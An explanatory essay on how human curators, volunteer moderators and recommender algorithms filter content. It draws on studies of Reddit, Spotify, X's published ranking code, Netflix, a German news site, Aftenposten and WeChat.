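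The figure is also what it would cost to hire people for those hours, which may be far less than the hours are worth to users or to Reddit. Reddit had 52 million daily users, so the measured work came to about a thirtieth of a second per user per day, and the wage bill would be under seven cents per user per year. This is the earlier shared-cost calculation on a very large scale, except that the moderators do the work unpaid.

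### The 2023 protest

Moderators own neither the site nor the tools they work with, and this became an open dispute in 2023, when Reddit ended free access to its API, which outside software uses to read from and post to the site. Many moderators relied on outside apps for tools that Reddit's own apps lacked, according to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024). The developer of Apollo, a popular app for browsing Reddit, estimated his new bill at $20 million a year. In the view of Fast Company Middle East, the charge was designed to kill such apps.

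Thousands of Reddit communities closed for 48 hours in protest. The chief executive, Steve Huffman, told NPR that the protest had not changed his plans (Michigan Public, *Reddit CEO Steve Huffman*, 2023). In another interview he compared the volunteer moderators to "landed gentry". Reddit then removed moderators who refused to reopen large subreddits and chose their replacements.

Moderators could close the communities that brought Reddit its visitors, and Reddit could dismiss the moderators. A year earlier, Li and colleagues had thought Reddit was unlikely to replace all its volunteers, because they know their communities so well. Reddit replaced only some of them, but the threat of replacement seems to have mattered more than their local knowledge. The low price of the work may also have weakened the moderators' position, since a company that could buy the same hours for 3% of its revenue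 has little reason to fear losing them, unless it also values contributions that hours don't measure.

The moderators may not have spoken for their members. In one sample, a tenth of moderators did 68% of the work, so a small group could do serious damage by stopping. *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators*, by J. Nathan Matias, describes an earlier blackout in 2015, when some communities censured or expelled moderators for joining without asking them. Other communities held votes and sent waves of private messages to push reluctant moderators into joining. Matias asks whether moderators are exploited workers, citizens keeping up public conversation, or oligarchs with little accountability, and the 2015 blackout shows some of each.

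### Ranking what moderators let through

Moderators also have little control over what happens to a post after they let it stay up. For years, Reddit's r/popular feed ranked posts from across the site in the same order for everyone. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) recorded the feed's top 100 posts every two minutes for nearly 11 months from March 2022. They then analysed a random 10,000 of the 134,661 posts recorded to infer what moved a post up or down.

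Activity mattered most. A post with twice as many votes in the past ten minutes had 161% higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later, and one with twice as many comments in total had 92% higher odds. The researchers also tracked "undesired" comments, which a language model had classed as toxic or which had already been removed. Doubling their share of a thread raised a post's odds of staying in the top 50 by only 3%, but of staying in the top 10 by 17%. These results don't show that Reddit designed the feed to reward hostility, though Chan and colleagues say they can't rule it out.

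Posts higher in the feed drew comments faster, and a slightly larger proportion of those comments were undesired. The study is observational, so cause could run either way. The models also explain only part of the posts' movement, and it is puzzling that posts with higher vote totals were less likely to stay. Still, it is fairly clear that moderators decide which posts survive in their own communities, software decides which of those the whole site sees, and a successful post brings its moderators more people to manage.

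Chan and colleagues say that moderators have little influence over such rankings, but this is their interpretation of how the site works, and the audit did not measure it. They suggest letting moderators adjust a feed's priorities with sliders, or offering feeds of posts that moderators have picked, much as the New York Times lets readers see only the comments its editors chose.

Reddit has moved towards personal feeds. Heise online's *More personalization* reported that Huffman said "r/popular sucks" and argued that it mainly showed what the most active users liked. Slashdot's *Reddit Is Getting a 'For You' Feed* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Reddit introduced a "For You" feed, which mixes posts from communities a user has joined with recommendations based on their interests and activity. Bell's *Reddit is adding a 'for you' feed for recommendations* (2026) describes a separate "Following"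 tab for joined communities. Outsiders will find "For You" harder to audit because there is no single order of posts to record.

### The case against curators

The Spotify studies provide good evidence of bias among human curators. Besides the tilt towards independent labels, New Music Friday editors gave a country's music a share of the playlist about 15 percentage points larger at home than abroad. Local taste may justify some of that difference. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) found moderators' removals generally fair, though moderators may decide borderline cases differently. Bias is easier to detect when curators publish one list for everybody, and the independent-label test depended on having such a list.

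Spotify's control of the most popular playlists is harder to defend. In 2017 its staff curated 24 of the 25 most-followed playlists on the platform, and the other was an automatic chart that Spotify also ran. Van Heerde warns that an artist would suffer severe financial consequences if Spotify dropped them from its playlists. Defenders can reply that listeners can still search for any song and that anyone can publish a playlist. Sean Parker, an early Facebook investor, is widely credited with making the singer Lorde famous through his. But most people's playlists have few followers, and such playlists had almost no effect on listening. The older system, in which music reached Americans through roughly 12,000 radio stations and 8,000 record shops, was also concentrated, with the major labels making 80 to 90% of sales.

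Reddit has a similar complaint about moderators who run many large communities. Since 31 March 2026 it has limited each person to moderating five communities with over 100,000 weekly visitors, as The Express Tribune's *Reddit is retiring r/popular* (2025) reported in advance. The limit spreads power among more volunteers, but it is also another case of the company deciding who may moderate.

Artists and labels upload more than 120,000 tracks to streaming services every day. At three minutes each, playing them all once would take 6,000 hours, or 750 people working eight-hour days. At $20 an hour, that would cost about $44 million a year, which is small beside Spotify's 2023 revenue of about $14.3 billion. A company could therefore afford to have people hear every track, but an editor may be able to tell from one hearing only whether a song is competent, not which of millions of listeners would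 love it. Most songs would also find too few listeners to justify even three minutes of an editor's time.

Curators manage the volume by looking at only part of it. Spotify's editors watch how listeners respond to a song on small playlists before promoting it, and moderators leave routine removals to bots. In August 2026, Reddit let more moderators try Rules Hub, an AI-powered tool (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*). Head-to-head tests can measure how well editors choose from what they do see, compared with software.

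Owners put pressure on every paid curator and, as Reddit showed, on unpaid ones too. Record labels used to pay for airplay on American radio. Spotify says it forbids the sale of playlist places, but it has its own financial interest in favoring cheaper music. Owners also influence automated recommendations, because they decide what the software aims for. Human curators can at least refuse to cooperate. In 2023 the volunteer moderators of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, went on strike because the company had stopped them from removing AI-generated posts. After negotiations, the company agreed to let them do so.

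## How does a recommender system decide what to show?

Like curators, recommender systems cope with volume by looking at only part of it, because making careful predictions about every post for every user would take too much computing power. The software finds candidate posts, predicts a range of reactions the user might have to each, combines those predictions into one score, and applies rules for variety and policy. It then logs what the user does, and engineers train the next version on those logs.

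X is the best public example of a recommender system. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) describes it as the only major social network to have published any of its recommendation code. Early releases left out most of the important numbers. On 13 August 2026 X added the real ranking weights and the filters for its "For You" feed, and it has updated the code several times since, most recently in early December. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* on the Russian site SecurityLab, lists the August weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces a request through the August code, and Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, describes the December changes. The last two accounts relied on AI to read the code, so small mistakes are possible, but the accounts agree on most of the figures they share.

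### Gathering candidates

When someone opens X's "For You" feed, several programs search for posts at once. One of them, Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, finds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by representing the user and each post as a list of numbers and retrieving the closest matches. The search narrows millions of posts to a few thousand. The software then removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted words. It ranks the remaining posts from followed and unfollowed accounts together, according to xAI's *x-algorithm* (2026), the company's own description of the code.

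This first cut removes far more posts than the ranking does. If none of the programs retrieves the reporter's water story for a resident who doesn't follow her, no later step can add it back.

### Predicting each reaction

The classic way to predict a reaction is matrix factorisation, which Netflix relied on about ten years ago. Picture a table with a row for every user and a column for every item. Most cells are empty, because nobody has seen most items. Here four people have rated three stories out of five, and Chloe hasn't yet seen the last one:

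| | Water story | Cup final | Stadium plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Dev | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chloe | 4 | 4 | ? |

The other three ratings for the stadium plan average 2.7. Matrix factorisation predicts better by finding a few numbers for each person and each story that reproduce the known ratings when the matching numbers are multiplied and the products added. Two numbers each are enough here. The water story gets (2, 0), the cup final (0, 2) and the stadium plan (1, 1). Asha gets (2, 1), Ben (1, 2), Dev (1, 1) and Chloe (2, 2). Asha's rating for the water story is then 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4, as in the table, and Chloe's predicted rating for the stadium plan is 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4.

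A person might call the first number an interest in local affairs and the second an interest in football, but nobody gives the software these categories. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them until its errors on the known ratings are small. Real systems use many more numbers, which often have no obvious meaning.

The method also takes much less storage. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) covers two million Netflix users and about 7,000 titles. A table with one cell for each pairing of user and title would have about 14 billion cells, while storing fifty numbers for each user and each title would take about 100 million.

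But matrix factorisation stores a fixed description of each person. If Chloe loses interest in football when the season ends, her description stays the same until the company recalculates it. Newer models work out a user's tastes from her history each time they make recommendations. The model that Zielnicki and colleagues built summarises a person's current preferences from the sequence of titles they have watched. It uses a form of attention, a technique from language models that gives each past title more or less weight depending on the context. The model needs numbers for each title and one shared set of rules for reading histories, so it does not grow as users join. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that going back to matrix factorisation would reduce engagement on Netflix by 4%.

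X made a similar change in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), it replaced hand-designed features with a transformer, the type of model behind modern chatbots, adapted from xAI's Grok-1. The new system, Phoenix, still uses parts of the older approach. It keeps a learned description of each user alongside her recent history, and its search for matching posts resembles the multiplication in Chloe's example.

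The ranking model then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate. They include the probabilities that the user will like, reply to, repost or report the post, copy its link, and follow or mute its author, as well as an estimate of how many seconds she will spend on it.

### Turning predictions into a score

The usual score is a weighted sum:

- Score = (weight for likes × probability of a like) + (weight for replies × probability of a reply) + the same for every other action

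Suppose the system has to order two posts for one user, and considers only likes and replies. A like has a weight of 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 1 | Score if a reply weighs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

Post A might be a notice about which districts should boil their water, and post B a furious thread about the utility's chief executive. For the same user and the same predictions, the notice ranks first if all the weights are equal, but the thread ranks well ahead if replies are weighted 10.

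The two posts tie when a reply has a weight of 1.5, so whoever sets the weight above or below that is choosing which kind of post ranks higher. This is an editorial decision, like YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time, even though the person making it never sees either post. Experiments can inform the choice, for example by showing that a higher reply weight brings people back more often, but someone still has to decide that return visits are the goal.

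In August, X gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply 5, which is the same ratio of one to ten. These are the weights that can be compared between the two versions:

| Predicted action | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send the post by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
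| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

The August code also weighted a repost at 1, a quote at 5, a click on an outside link at 0.2 and each predicted second of viewing at 0.004. The December version gives bookmarks no weight, and the formula doesn't include hashtags.

The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will do something, not the number of people who have already done it. After the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's engineers added a comment to the code the next day to correct this. With the August weights, post A scores 0.10 and post B 0.27. If the model also predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that this user will report B, B loses 0.234 and drops to 0.036, below A. Another user who is very unlikely to report B would still see it first.

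According to the comment, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would barely affect the score without a large weight. The weights reflect both how rare an action is and how much X cares about it, so readers can't infer the company's values from the table alone. Copying a link may have forty times the weight of a like partly because people seldom do it.

Changes in the weights over time are more informative. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* reported that a reply was worth 27 retweets in the code Twitter published in 2023. In August 2026 it was worth five. The weight on "not interested" has risen in four steps since then, and the first two were exactly 10% each, which suggests that someone is adjusting it by hand. Frequent changes are normal. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What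 does it tell us?* noted that the 2023 file had already changed once by the time the article appeared.

Companies can also intervene more directly. Mick found that X now labels posts that fish for replies. According to X, predicted replies to a labelled post won't count towards its score, but the last switch for this rule is missing from the public code, so Mick can only guess that it is on. Brown (2026) recounts in *Democracy Needs Reach* that Elon Musk ordered engineers in 2023 to promote his own posts to all users.

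Outsiders can't check for everything of this kind using the published code. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said that people can run the ranker themselves. However, they can run only a smaller configuration with synthetic data. They have the real weights but not the real probabilities, so they can't work out what score an actual post received. In Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the social scientist Gregor Wiedemann points out that earlier code openly included preferences for Musk's posts. A preference that a transformer had picked up in training would be spread across its learned numbers, so reading the code wouldn't reveal it.

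### Rules for variety and policy

X adjusts the scores before it ranks the posts. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and no post falls below 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%, and so do replies and reposts from accounts she does follow. If the reporter posts three times about the water and each post has a raw score of 0.40, the adjusted scores are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.175 for a follower, and 0.30, 0.19 and 0.13 for users who don't follow the reporter. An editor might also avoid running three stories by one reporter on the front page, but she could make an exception for a public health emergency, while X applies the same multiplier whatever the subject.

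Another step reorders the leading candidates so that similar posts don't crowd together, at some cost in total score.

A separate system enforces policy. It can allow a post, put it behind a warning or remove it from the feed, and it skips 26 of its checks when the user follows the author. Some of these checks are spam detectors that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, so they also catch innocent posts. X accepts that risk for posts from authors the user doesn't follow. The reporter's story could therefore appear on her profile and get likes from her regular readers without reaching any new ones. One filter exists only to comply with Brazilian law on the 2026 elections.

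The software selects 50 posts to show 35, so that the feed has no gaps if policy checks remove some. It can then reorder the posts again so that advertisements appear next to suitable material.

### Learning from its own choices

The logs record how people react to the posts they see, in the positions where they see them, but not how they would have reacted to posts they weren't shown.

Suppose two stories are equally good, and 10% of the users who notice each story click on it. The system happens to put one in the first slot, where 600 of 1,000 users notice it, and the other in the tenth, where 200 do. The first gets 60 clicks and the second 20. A system that ignores position will estimate that the first story is three times as appealing and keep it at the top, creating a feedback loop in which it collects more of the same evidence the next day.

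A platform can correct for position by dividing each story's clicks by the number of people who noticed it, if it can estimate that number. It can also shuffle some recommendations at random and compare the results, although some users then get a worse feed. Zielnicki and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Netflix, randomly raising or lowering the share of recommendations from different categories. They used it to check a model that separates a viewer's taste for a title from the effect of showing it to her. They estimate that recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that she watches it, so estimates of taste based on viewing alone would include some of the recommender's influence.

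Loops can form around a single person too. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, imagines a woman who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring and she moves on, but her feed may keep showing her videos about the illness. Each one she watches then looks like further interest. Watch time can't reliably show whether she finished a video because she enjoyed it, was frightened by it or was checking whether it was true. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that a Stanford-led study found a related problem on X, where the feed wrongly treats outrage as interest.

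The same process can make popular authors more popular. Brown cites research by Zhu and Lerman in which the top 20% of Twitter users had over 96% of all followers and 93% of retweets. That research dates from the beginning of 2016, when Twitter's feed was still almost purely chronological, so people's choices of whom to follow and retweet can evidently produce extreme inequality without a recommender's predictions. A recommender that learns from follower and repost data starts from that inequality and may add to it.

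### New users, new posts and breaking news

A system that predicts from past behaviour can't make a useful prediction about a new story. The story's column in the ratings table is empty, so any pair of numbers fits it equally well. Engineers call this the cold-start problem. Zielnicki and colleagues could estimate demand for titles that Netflix didn't yet carry only after adding descriptions of each title, including labels that people had written. A system can use these human judgements about what a film is like until viewers supply some data.

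X gives some new posts a trial. Under the August code, X could move one post up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed if the post had fewer than 1,000 views and its author had fewer than 1,000 followers. By December, X had raised the follower limit to 50,000, limited the trial to a post's first two hours or 200 views, and restricted it to people who read the post's language. Mick thinks posts containing only an image may not get a trial, because they have no identifiable language.

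New users are a similar problem. A model that reads histories can start adjusting after a few clicks, without waiting for a full retraining, but those few clicks then strongly influence its recommendations. The August code has a setting, off by default, that would show newcomers almost nothing but posts from accounts they follow until X has more data about them.

Breaking news combines several of these difficulties. When the water utility announces that residents must boil their water, the post has no reactions yet. If residents have always scrolled past the utility's notices, a model trained on those notices will predict that they'll ignore this one. The prediction will improve only if enough people see the notice and react. A chronological feed would show it to every follower who was online, and an editor would recognise its importance from the words alone. A model that processes the text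 could come closer to the editor's judgment, provided its training included similar emergencies.

Antipov and Mick both report that "For You" drops posts after 48 hours, although *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that the limit varies by the source of candidate posts. A warning that stays in force for a week could therefore disappear from most feeds while residents still needed it.

### A missing input

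A recommender system can also go wrong because of an ordinary software fault. On 13 July 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that the ranking had been missing data about mutual follows (pairs of people who follow each other). Friends therefore appeared less often in people's replies, and Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* quoted him as saying that replies felt "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize". The summary of MediaPost's *X* (2026) suggested that the fault may also have put more posts from outside users' networks in the main feed.

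Faults like this are hard to spot because the model still produces a probability for every action and the feed still fills up. The logs also record replies to strangers, which look like evidence that users want to talk to strangers.

The August code probably contains the same repair. When a user and the author of an original post follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight of 5. With this bonus, post B's score would rise from 0.27 to 1.02, but post A's would rise only from 0.10 to 0.25 because the user is unlikely to reply to it. Bier described the problem as missing data, but setting the size of the bonus and attaching it to replies were choices about what the feed is for.

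One user's count suggests the repair had a noticeable effect. In *Twitter Thoughts For You*, thezvi had an AI model go through the first 300 items in his feed before and after the repair, and the share from accounts he followed rose from 27% to 37%. This is only one feed, and X may have changed other things in the same period.

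## Do editors or algorithms choose better?

X's code shows how a feed ranks posts, but not whether a person would have ranked them better. Testing that requires an experiment in which editors and software fill the same space for similar readers, and few news organisations have run one. The fullest took place on the home page of a large German news site. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) is a draft paper describing that experiment, and the journal *Management Science* later published a revised version.

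### One slot on a German home page

The site had more than 20 million visitors a month, no paywall, and earned most of its money from advertising. From December 2017 to May 2018, it randomly assigned each visit to one of two home pages. On one, the editor decided where every article went. On the other, the first three articles stayed the same and an algorithm chose the fourth from the roughly 80 that editors had selected for the page.

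The algorithm used a method that Google engineers published in 2010 for Google News. It estimated how likely the reader was to click on articles in each of many narrow categories, using her own past clicks and what other readers were clicking on at the time. It then showed her an article from the most promising category, typically one that the editor had placed about ten slots lower. For a reader with no history, it used only other readers' clicks.

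Comparing choices for the same slot matters because a high position attracts clicks whatever is placed there, as Spotify's New Music Friday lists showed. But editors had already found the stories and decided which belonged on the page. The experiment therefore tests only whether software can order those stories better than an editor, in a slot that received about 3% of the site's clicks.

### Four percent more clicks, or one percent fewer

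The draft's main estimate is that the algorithm raised clicks on the fourth slot by about 4%. Visitors clicked there about 27 times per 1,000 visits, so the gain is roughly one extra click per 1,000 visits. But a simple comparison of all the visits shows 1.1% fewer clicks under the algorithm.

The 4% comes from comparing each reader's behavior on visits when she saw the algorithm's pick with her behavior on visits when she saw the editor's. This removes differences between readers, but it leaves out everyone who came only once, about a fifth of the sample, and gives less weight to people who came only a few times. The algorithm served these readers worst. The editor's picks did better with readers who had made up to three earlier visits, the algorithm pulled ahead at about five, and by 50 visits it was getting 18.5% more clicks. More data added little after that.

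Chance decided which page each visitor saw, so the plain comparison is already fair. The 1.1% fall is therefore a better guide than the 4% to what the site would have gained by giving the slot to the algorithm for everybody, because the 4% describes people who keep coming back.

The draft's business case depends on which estimate is used. Claussen and colleagues apply a 3.75% rise to the site's 120 million monthly clicks, which gives 4.5 million more clicks and about $18,270 a month in added advertising revenue. Employing a data scientist would cost about $7,200 a month. With a 1.1% fall instead, the same calculation gives a loss of about $5,400 a month in advertising revenue. Both calculations assume that the whole page would respond as one slot did.

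The point at which the algorithm catches up with editors is also uncertain. In *New Research Examines Algorithms vs Editors*, an account of a 2019 draft, Aeppel reports that the two perform about equally at around ten visits. Sen told him that recommendation algorithms don't produce the 40% or 50% rise in engagement that some researchers had hypothesised.

### Where the editor did better

Editors also did better when the news was surprising. During the experiment, German parties were negotiating a coalition government and German athletes were winning gold medals at the Winter Olympics. On days with sudden developments in politics or sport, the algorithm's version of the slot drew fewer clicks on stories about that subject than the editor's did. A system that learns from clicks would be expected to do worse on breaking news.

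A programming error gave the researchers a second experiment. The code specified 2017 as the year of the data to load, so from 1 to 6 January 2018 the algorithm received no new information about individual readers. Its clicks fell to 11% below the editor's, and the gap grew each day. The drop was smaller for readers with a long history. The algorithm's information about a reader became outdated within days, presumably because interest in a news story fades that quickly.

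For readers whose habits were close to the average, the algorithm matched the editor even without personal data. It did worse at first for readers with unusual habits, though it also learned more about them from each extra visit. Kizielewicz (2023) reports in *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation* that experienced editors did better against the algorithm than less experienced ones.

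Readers might also have clicked because they liked the idea of a personal service, regardless of the article. To check this, the researchers ran an online test in which 1,413 people saw randomly chosen articles labelled as recommended for them, labelled as the editor's choice, or unlabelled. The labels made no difference to clicks.

The experiment used a single algorithm whose only data on readers were clicks and categories, so the editor's advantage on surprising days may be smaller against newer models that process a story's text.

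### Using both

The abstract of the published version, *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024), reports the same broad result, that algorithms can beat editors on average but editors do relatively better when personal data are thin or preferences vary more. It adds that the best combination of the two could raise clicks by up to 13%. That figure is calculated from the experiment's results, since no visitors saw a page that switched between editor and algorithm according to which was likely to do better. A site could come close to that gain by keeping the editor's order for newcomers and on days of big news, and personalising the page for regular readers.

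*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner et al., 2025) reports a 34-day test with about 58,000 subscribers to Aftenposten, Norway's largest national newspaper. Editors place the first four articles on the page and a few lower down, and software fills the rest from articles the editors allow. The software usually ranks articles by popularity, recency (including a news value that journalists assign) and past click rates. In the test version, a prediction of the individual reader's taste made up 20% of the score.

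The share of displayed articles that readers clicked on rose by 14.6%, but clicks per reader rose by only 1.2%. Most of the improvement came from readers scrolling past 11.7% fewer articles to find about as much to read. By Herbert Simon's test this is a success, because the page took less attention for the same result. The drop in scrolling could also mean that some readers lost interest sooner, although readers spent slightly longer on each article they opened. Three of the six researchers worked for Schibsted, the newspaper's owner. The comparison group saw the usual hybrid page, so the test can't show how either version would compare with editors alone.

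An algorithm can also gain clicks in one part of a page by drawing them from another. Holzleitner and colleagues recount that when Google first tried its 2010 method, recommended stories got 30% more clicks than under its previous recommender, but the click rate for the whole home page stayed flat. Readers had apparently moved from one part of the page to another, although they visited more often. On the German site, the other slots gained clicks from readers the algorithm had a lot of data on and lost clicks from readers it had little data on.

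### What Netflix would lose

There is no editor to compare with Netflix's recommender, but Zielnicki and colleagues estimated how much the current recommender adds over simpler ones. They fitted a model to 35 days of American viewing in early 2025 and used it to simulate replacing the recommender. Engagement, meaning the chance that a user plays anything on a given day, would fall by 4% with matrix factorisation, by 12% if everybody saw the most popular titles, and by 16% if the recommendations were random.

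Random picks did less damage than one might expect because people can still search, the simulation didn't change the "continue watching" row, and every pick came from a catalogue that Netflix had already assembled.

The study also asks why people watch what Netflix recommends to them. It compares users who were recommended a title with average users who weren't, and splits the difference in their chance of watching into three parts. Invented numbers close to the study's averages show how this works:

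| Viewers per 1,000 users | Title not recommended | Title recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Average users | 1 | 3 |
| Users Netflix chooses for the title | 16 | 30 |

The gap to explain is 30 minus 1, or 29 viewers:

- **Selection** accounts for 15 of them. The chosen users were more likely to watch anyway (16 against 1).
- **Exposure** accounts for 2. Recommending the title to anybody at all raises viewing from 1 to 3.
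- **Targeting** accounts for the other 12. A recommendation adds 14 viewers among the chosen users but only 2 among average ones.

The study's own shares are 51.3% for selection, 6.8% for exposure and 41.9% for targeting. In the example, 16 of the 30 people who watched after a recommendation would have watched without it, so a company that credited its recommender with all 30 would report about twice its real effect. Of the 14 viewers the recommender added, 12 came from showing the title to the right people. Targeting helped moderately popular titles most, because hits appeal to almost everyone and the most obscure titles are hard to match with anybody.

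These results depend on the model's assumption that a recommendation makes a given title more attractive by the same amount for every user. The chosen users respond more because they were already closer to watching, so the size of the targeting share follows partly from that assumption. In the experiment that randomly changed the mix of recommendations, the model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated with the results at 0.86. That is good evidence about modest changes, but replacing the entire recommender is a much larger change. The simulated matrix factorisation was also a basic, untuned version, which may exaggerate the 4%. On the other hand, the simulation leaves out any loss that might occur if users came to trust a worse recommender less.

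Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it. The sixth, Guy Aridor, was a paid contractor and has no stake now. Netflix benefits from the finding that its recommender is valuable, and outsiders don't have the viewing data to repeat the analysis. The authors are careful to draw no precise conclusion about whether the extra viewing leaves users better off, though a company might be tempted to claim that it does.

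### Friends against software

People also find articles through friends, who choose without regard to what the platform wants to maximise. Top Stories, a channel in the Chinese messaging and social media app WeChat, shows articles that friends have marked with a "wow" button, newest first, along with others selected by an algorithm. Huang, Ji and Lin (2025), in *Algorithms vs. Peers*, randomly divided 2.1 million users into three groups for two weeks in January 2022. One group got the algorithm's picks, another got articles shared by friends, with the friends' names, and the third got shared articles without the names.

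The researchers wanted to know which source got people to read about new topics. WeChat sorts articles into 60 topics, and the researchers counted an article as novel if the user had not clicked on any article on that topic in the previous month.

Articles shared by friends were about 1.3% more likely than the algorithm's to be on a topic new to the reader. But the articles people clicked on were 2.8% more likely to be on a new topic in the algorithm's group than in the group that saw shared articles without the friends' names. Adding the names closed about a quarter of that gap. In every group, the odds of a click on an article were roughly half as high if its topic was new to the reader.

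A likely explanation is that friends share what interests them, while the algorithm picks unfamiliar topics that a particular user might try. Huang and colleagues conclude that fears of algorithms trapping people in "filter bubbles" are overstated. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because the differences are small and a new topic label doesn't mean a new point of view. An article about schools and one about religion could take the same political line. Two of the three authors list an affiliation with the WeChat group at Tencent, which owns the app. The true differences may be somewhat larger than measured, because WeChat filled the feed with algorithmic picks when friends' articles ran out.

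### Narrower people, wider markets

Studies of recommenders and diversity seem to contradict each other, partly because "diversity" can mean either the range of things one person consumes or how widely consumption is spread across a whole market. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which four users each consume a different item, and then a recommender leads all of them to consume the same two of those items. Each user now consumes two items instead of one, but the number of different items consumed across the market has fallen from four to two.

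Their own experiment found the reverse. In spring 2019, Spotify offered ten podcasts to each of 852,937 subscribers who had never played one on the service. One group saw podcasts popular among people of the same age, gender and country, and the other saw podcasts that software had picked for each subscriber based on their taste in music. The personal lists raised podcast streams by 28.9%, from about 77 to 99 per 1,000 subscribers over two weeks, mainly because more people tried a podcast. Among those who did, each person's listening was 11.5% less varied across categories such as comedy or true crime, and listeners differed from one another 6% more.

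The German experiment also found that the algorithm narrowed people's reading. It measured concentration by squaring the share of a reader's clicks that went to each broad subject, adding the squares and multiplying by 10,000, so a reader who clicked only on politics would score 10,000. The average score was about 7,500, and the algorithm raised it by 6% for clicks on the fourth slot. For a reader of two subjects, that is like moving from an 85–15 split between politics and sport to about 88–12. The change was small, but it grew as readers returned and was larger for those whose reading was already narrow. This was predictable, because the algorithm's task was to find each reader's favourite category.

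In contrast, an experiment by Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar at an online retailer found that introducing recommendations left each shopper's range the same or slightly wider, and concentrated total sales on fewer products. Their recommender suggested what similar customers had bought, which tends to steer everyone towards the same things. The main results line up like this:

| Setting | Compared with | Each person's range | The whole market or audience |
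|---|---|---|---|
| German news site | Editor's order | Narrower | – |
| Spotify podcasts | Lists of popular podcasts | Narrower | Wider |
| Online retailer | No recommendations | Same or wider | Narrower |
| Aftenposten | Ranking the same for all | – | Slightly wider |
| Netflix (simulated) | List of popular titles | – | Wider |

Much of the disagreement about markets comes from what recommendations are compared with. A list of popular items sends everybody to the same few, so almost any personal list will spread consumption more widely. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a test at the furniture seller Wayfair in which personal recommendations produced more varied sales overall than popularity lists did. The type of algorithm also matters. On the same kind of concentration score, applied to titles, Netflix's market would be 42.5% more concentrated under a popularity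 list and 37.5% more concentrated under matrix factorisation, which also personalises recommendations.

The effects over time may matter most, and experiments lasting a few weeks can't measure much of them. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated repeated choices, starting from the real records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. It varied how often simulated users accepted a recommendation instead of choosing for themselves, and regularly retrained the recommenders on the resulting choices. At the end, users who relied more on recommendations often had a wider range of choices. An earlier simulation, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), found the same for most recommenders, along with a narrower market.

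But when Barlacchi and colleagues followed the simulated people over time, each person's range shrank under every recommender tested, at any fixed level of reliance. The German readers' growing concentration is consistent with this. The result is affected by the simulation's rules for unaided choice, under which people drew 80% of their options from items that were already popular or that they had consumed before. Their range was therefore narrow even without a recommender, and a person who browses widely might lose more variety by relying on one.

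### The scoreboard

These comparisons all judge a filter mainly by clicks, streams or plays, which recommender systems learn to predict. An editor or a friend may have had a different aim. Claussen and colleagues reply that the German editors wanted clicks too, since the categories they favoured on the home page also had the most readers. They add that if the editors didn't care about clicks at all, the experiment gives an upper bound on the value of the algorithm's data.

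An editor's choice can also succeed without getting a click. If an editor puts "Boil your water until Friday" in the fourth slot, a resident can learn what she needs from the headline without opening the article. A story about a footballer's divorce would get more clicks in that slot.

Under Aftenposten's personal ranking, the proportion of clicks that readers abandoned almost at once didn't change, so the ranking probably wasn't promoting clickbait. A Japanese study summarised by Holzleitner and colleagues found that low-quality articles often attracted many clicks but that readers were less likely to finish them. When the Dutch news service Blendle added reasons to its recommendations, people didn't open more articles. The test counted only openings, so it couldn't show whether the reasons helped anyone judge what to read.

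*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) comes closest to measuring whether a recommender informs people. In a field experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, recommendations changed users' beliefs about a film's quality and prompted them to find out more about it. But predicting whether someone will enjoy a film is a much simpler kind of interpretation than judging whether a utility's test results are alarming.

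None of the experiments tested whether readers understood the news better or trusted it for good reason, and what users say they value in surveys can differ from what they click on. A news site could measure understanding and trust in a trial like the German one by asking a sample of each group, some weeks later, a few factual questions about the main stories and how much they believed what they had read.

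## Why did ranked feeds replace editors and chronological lists?
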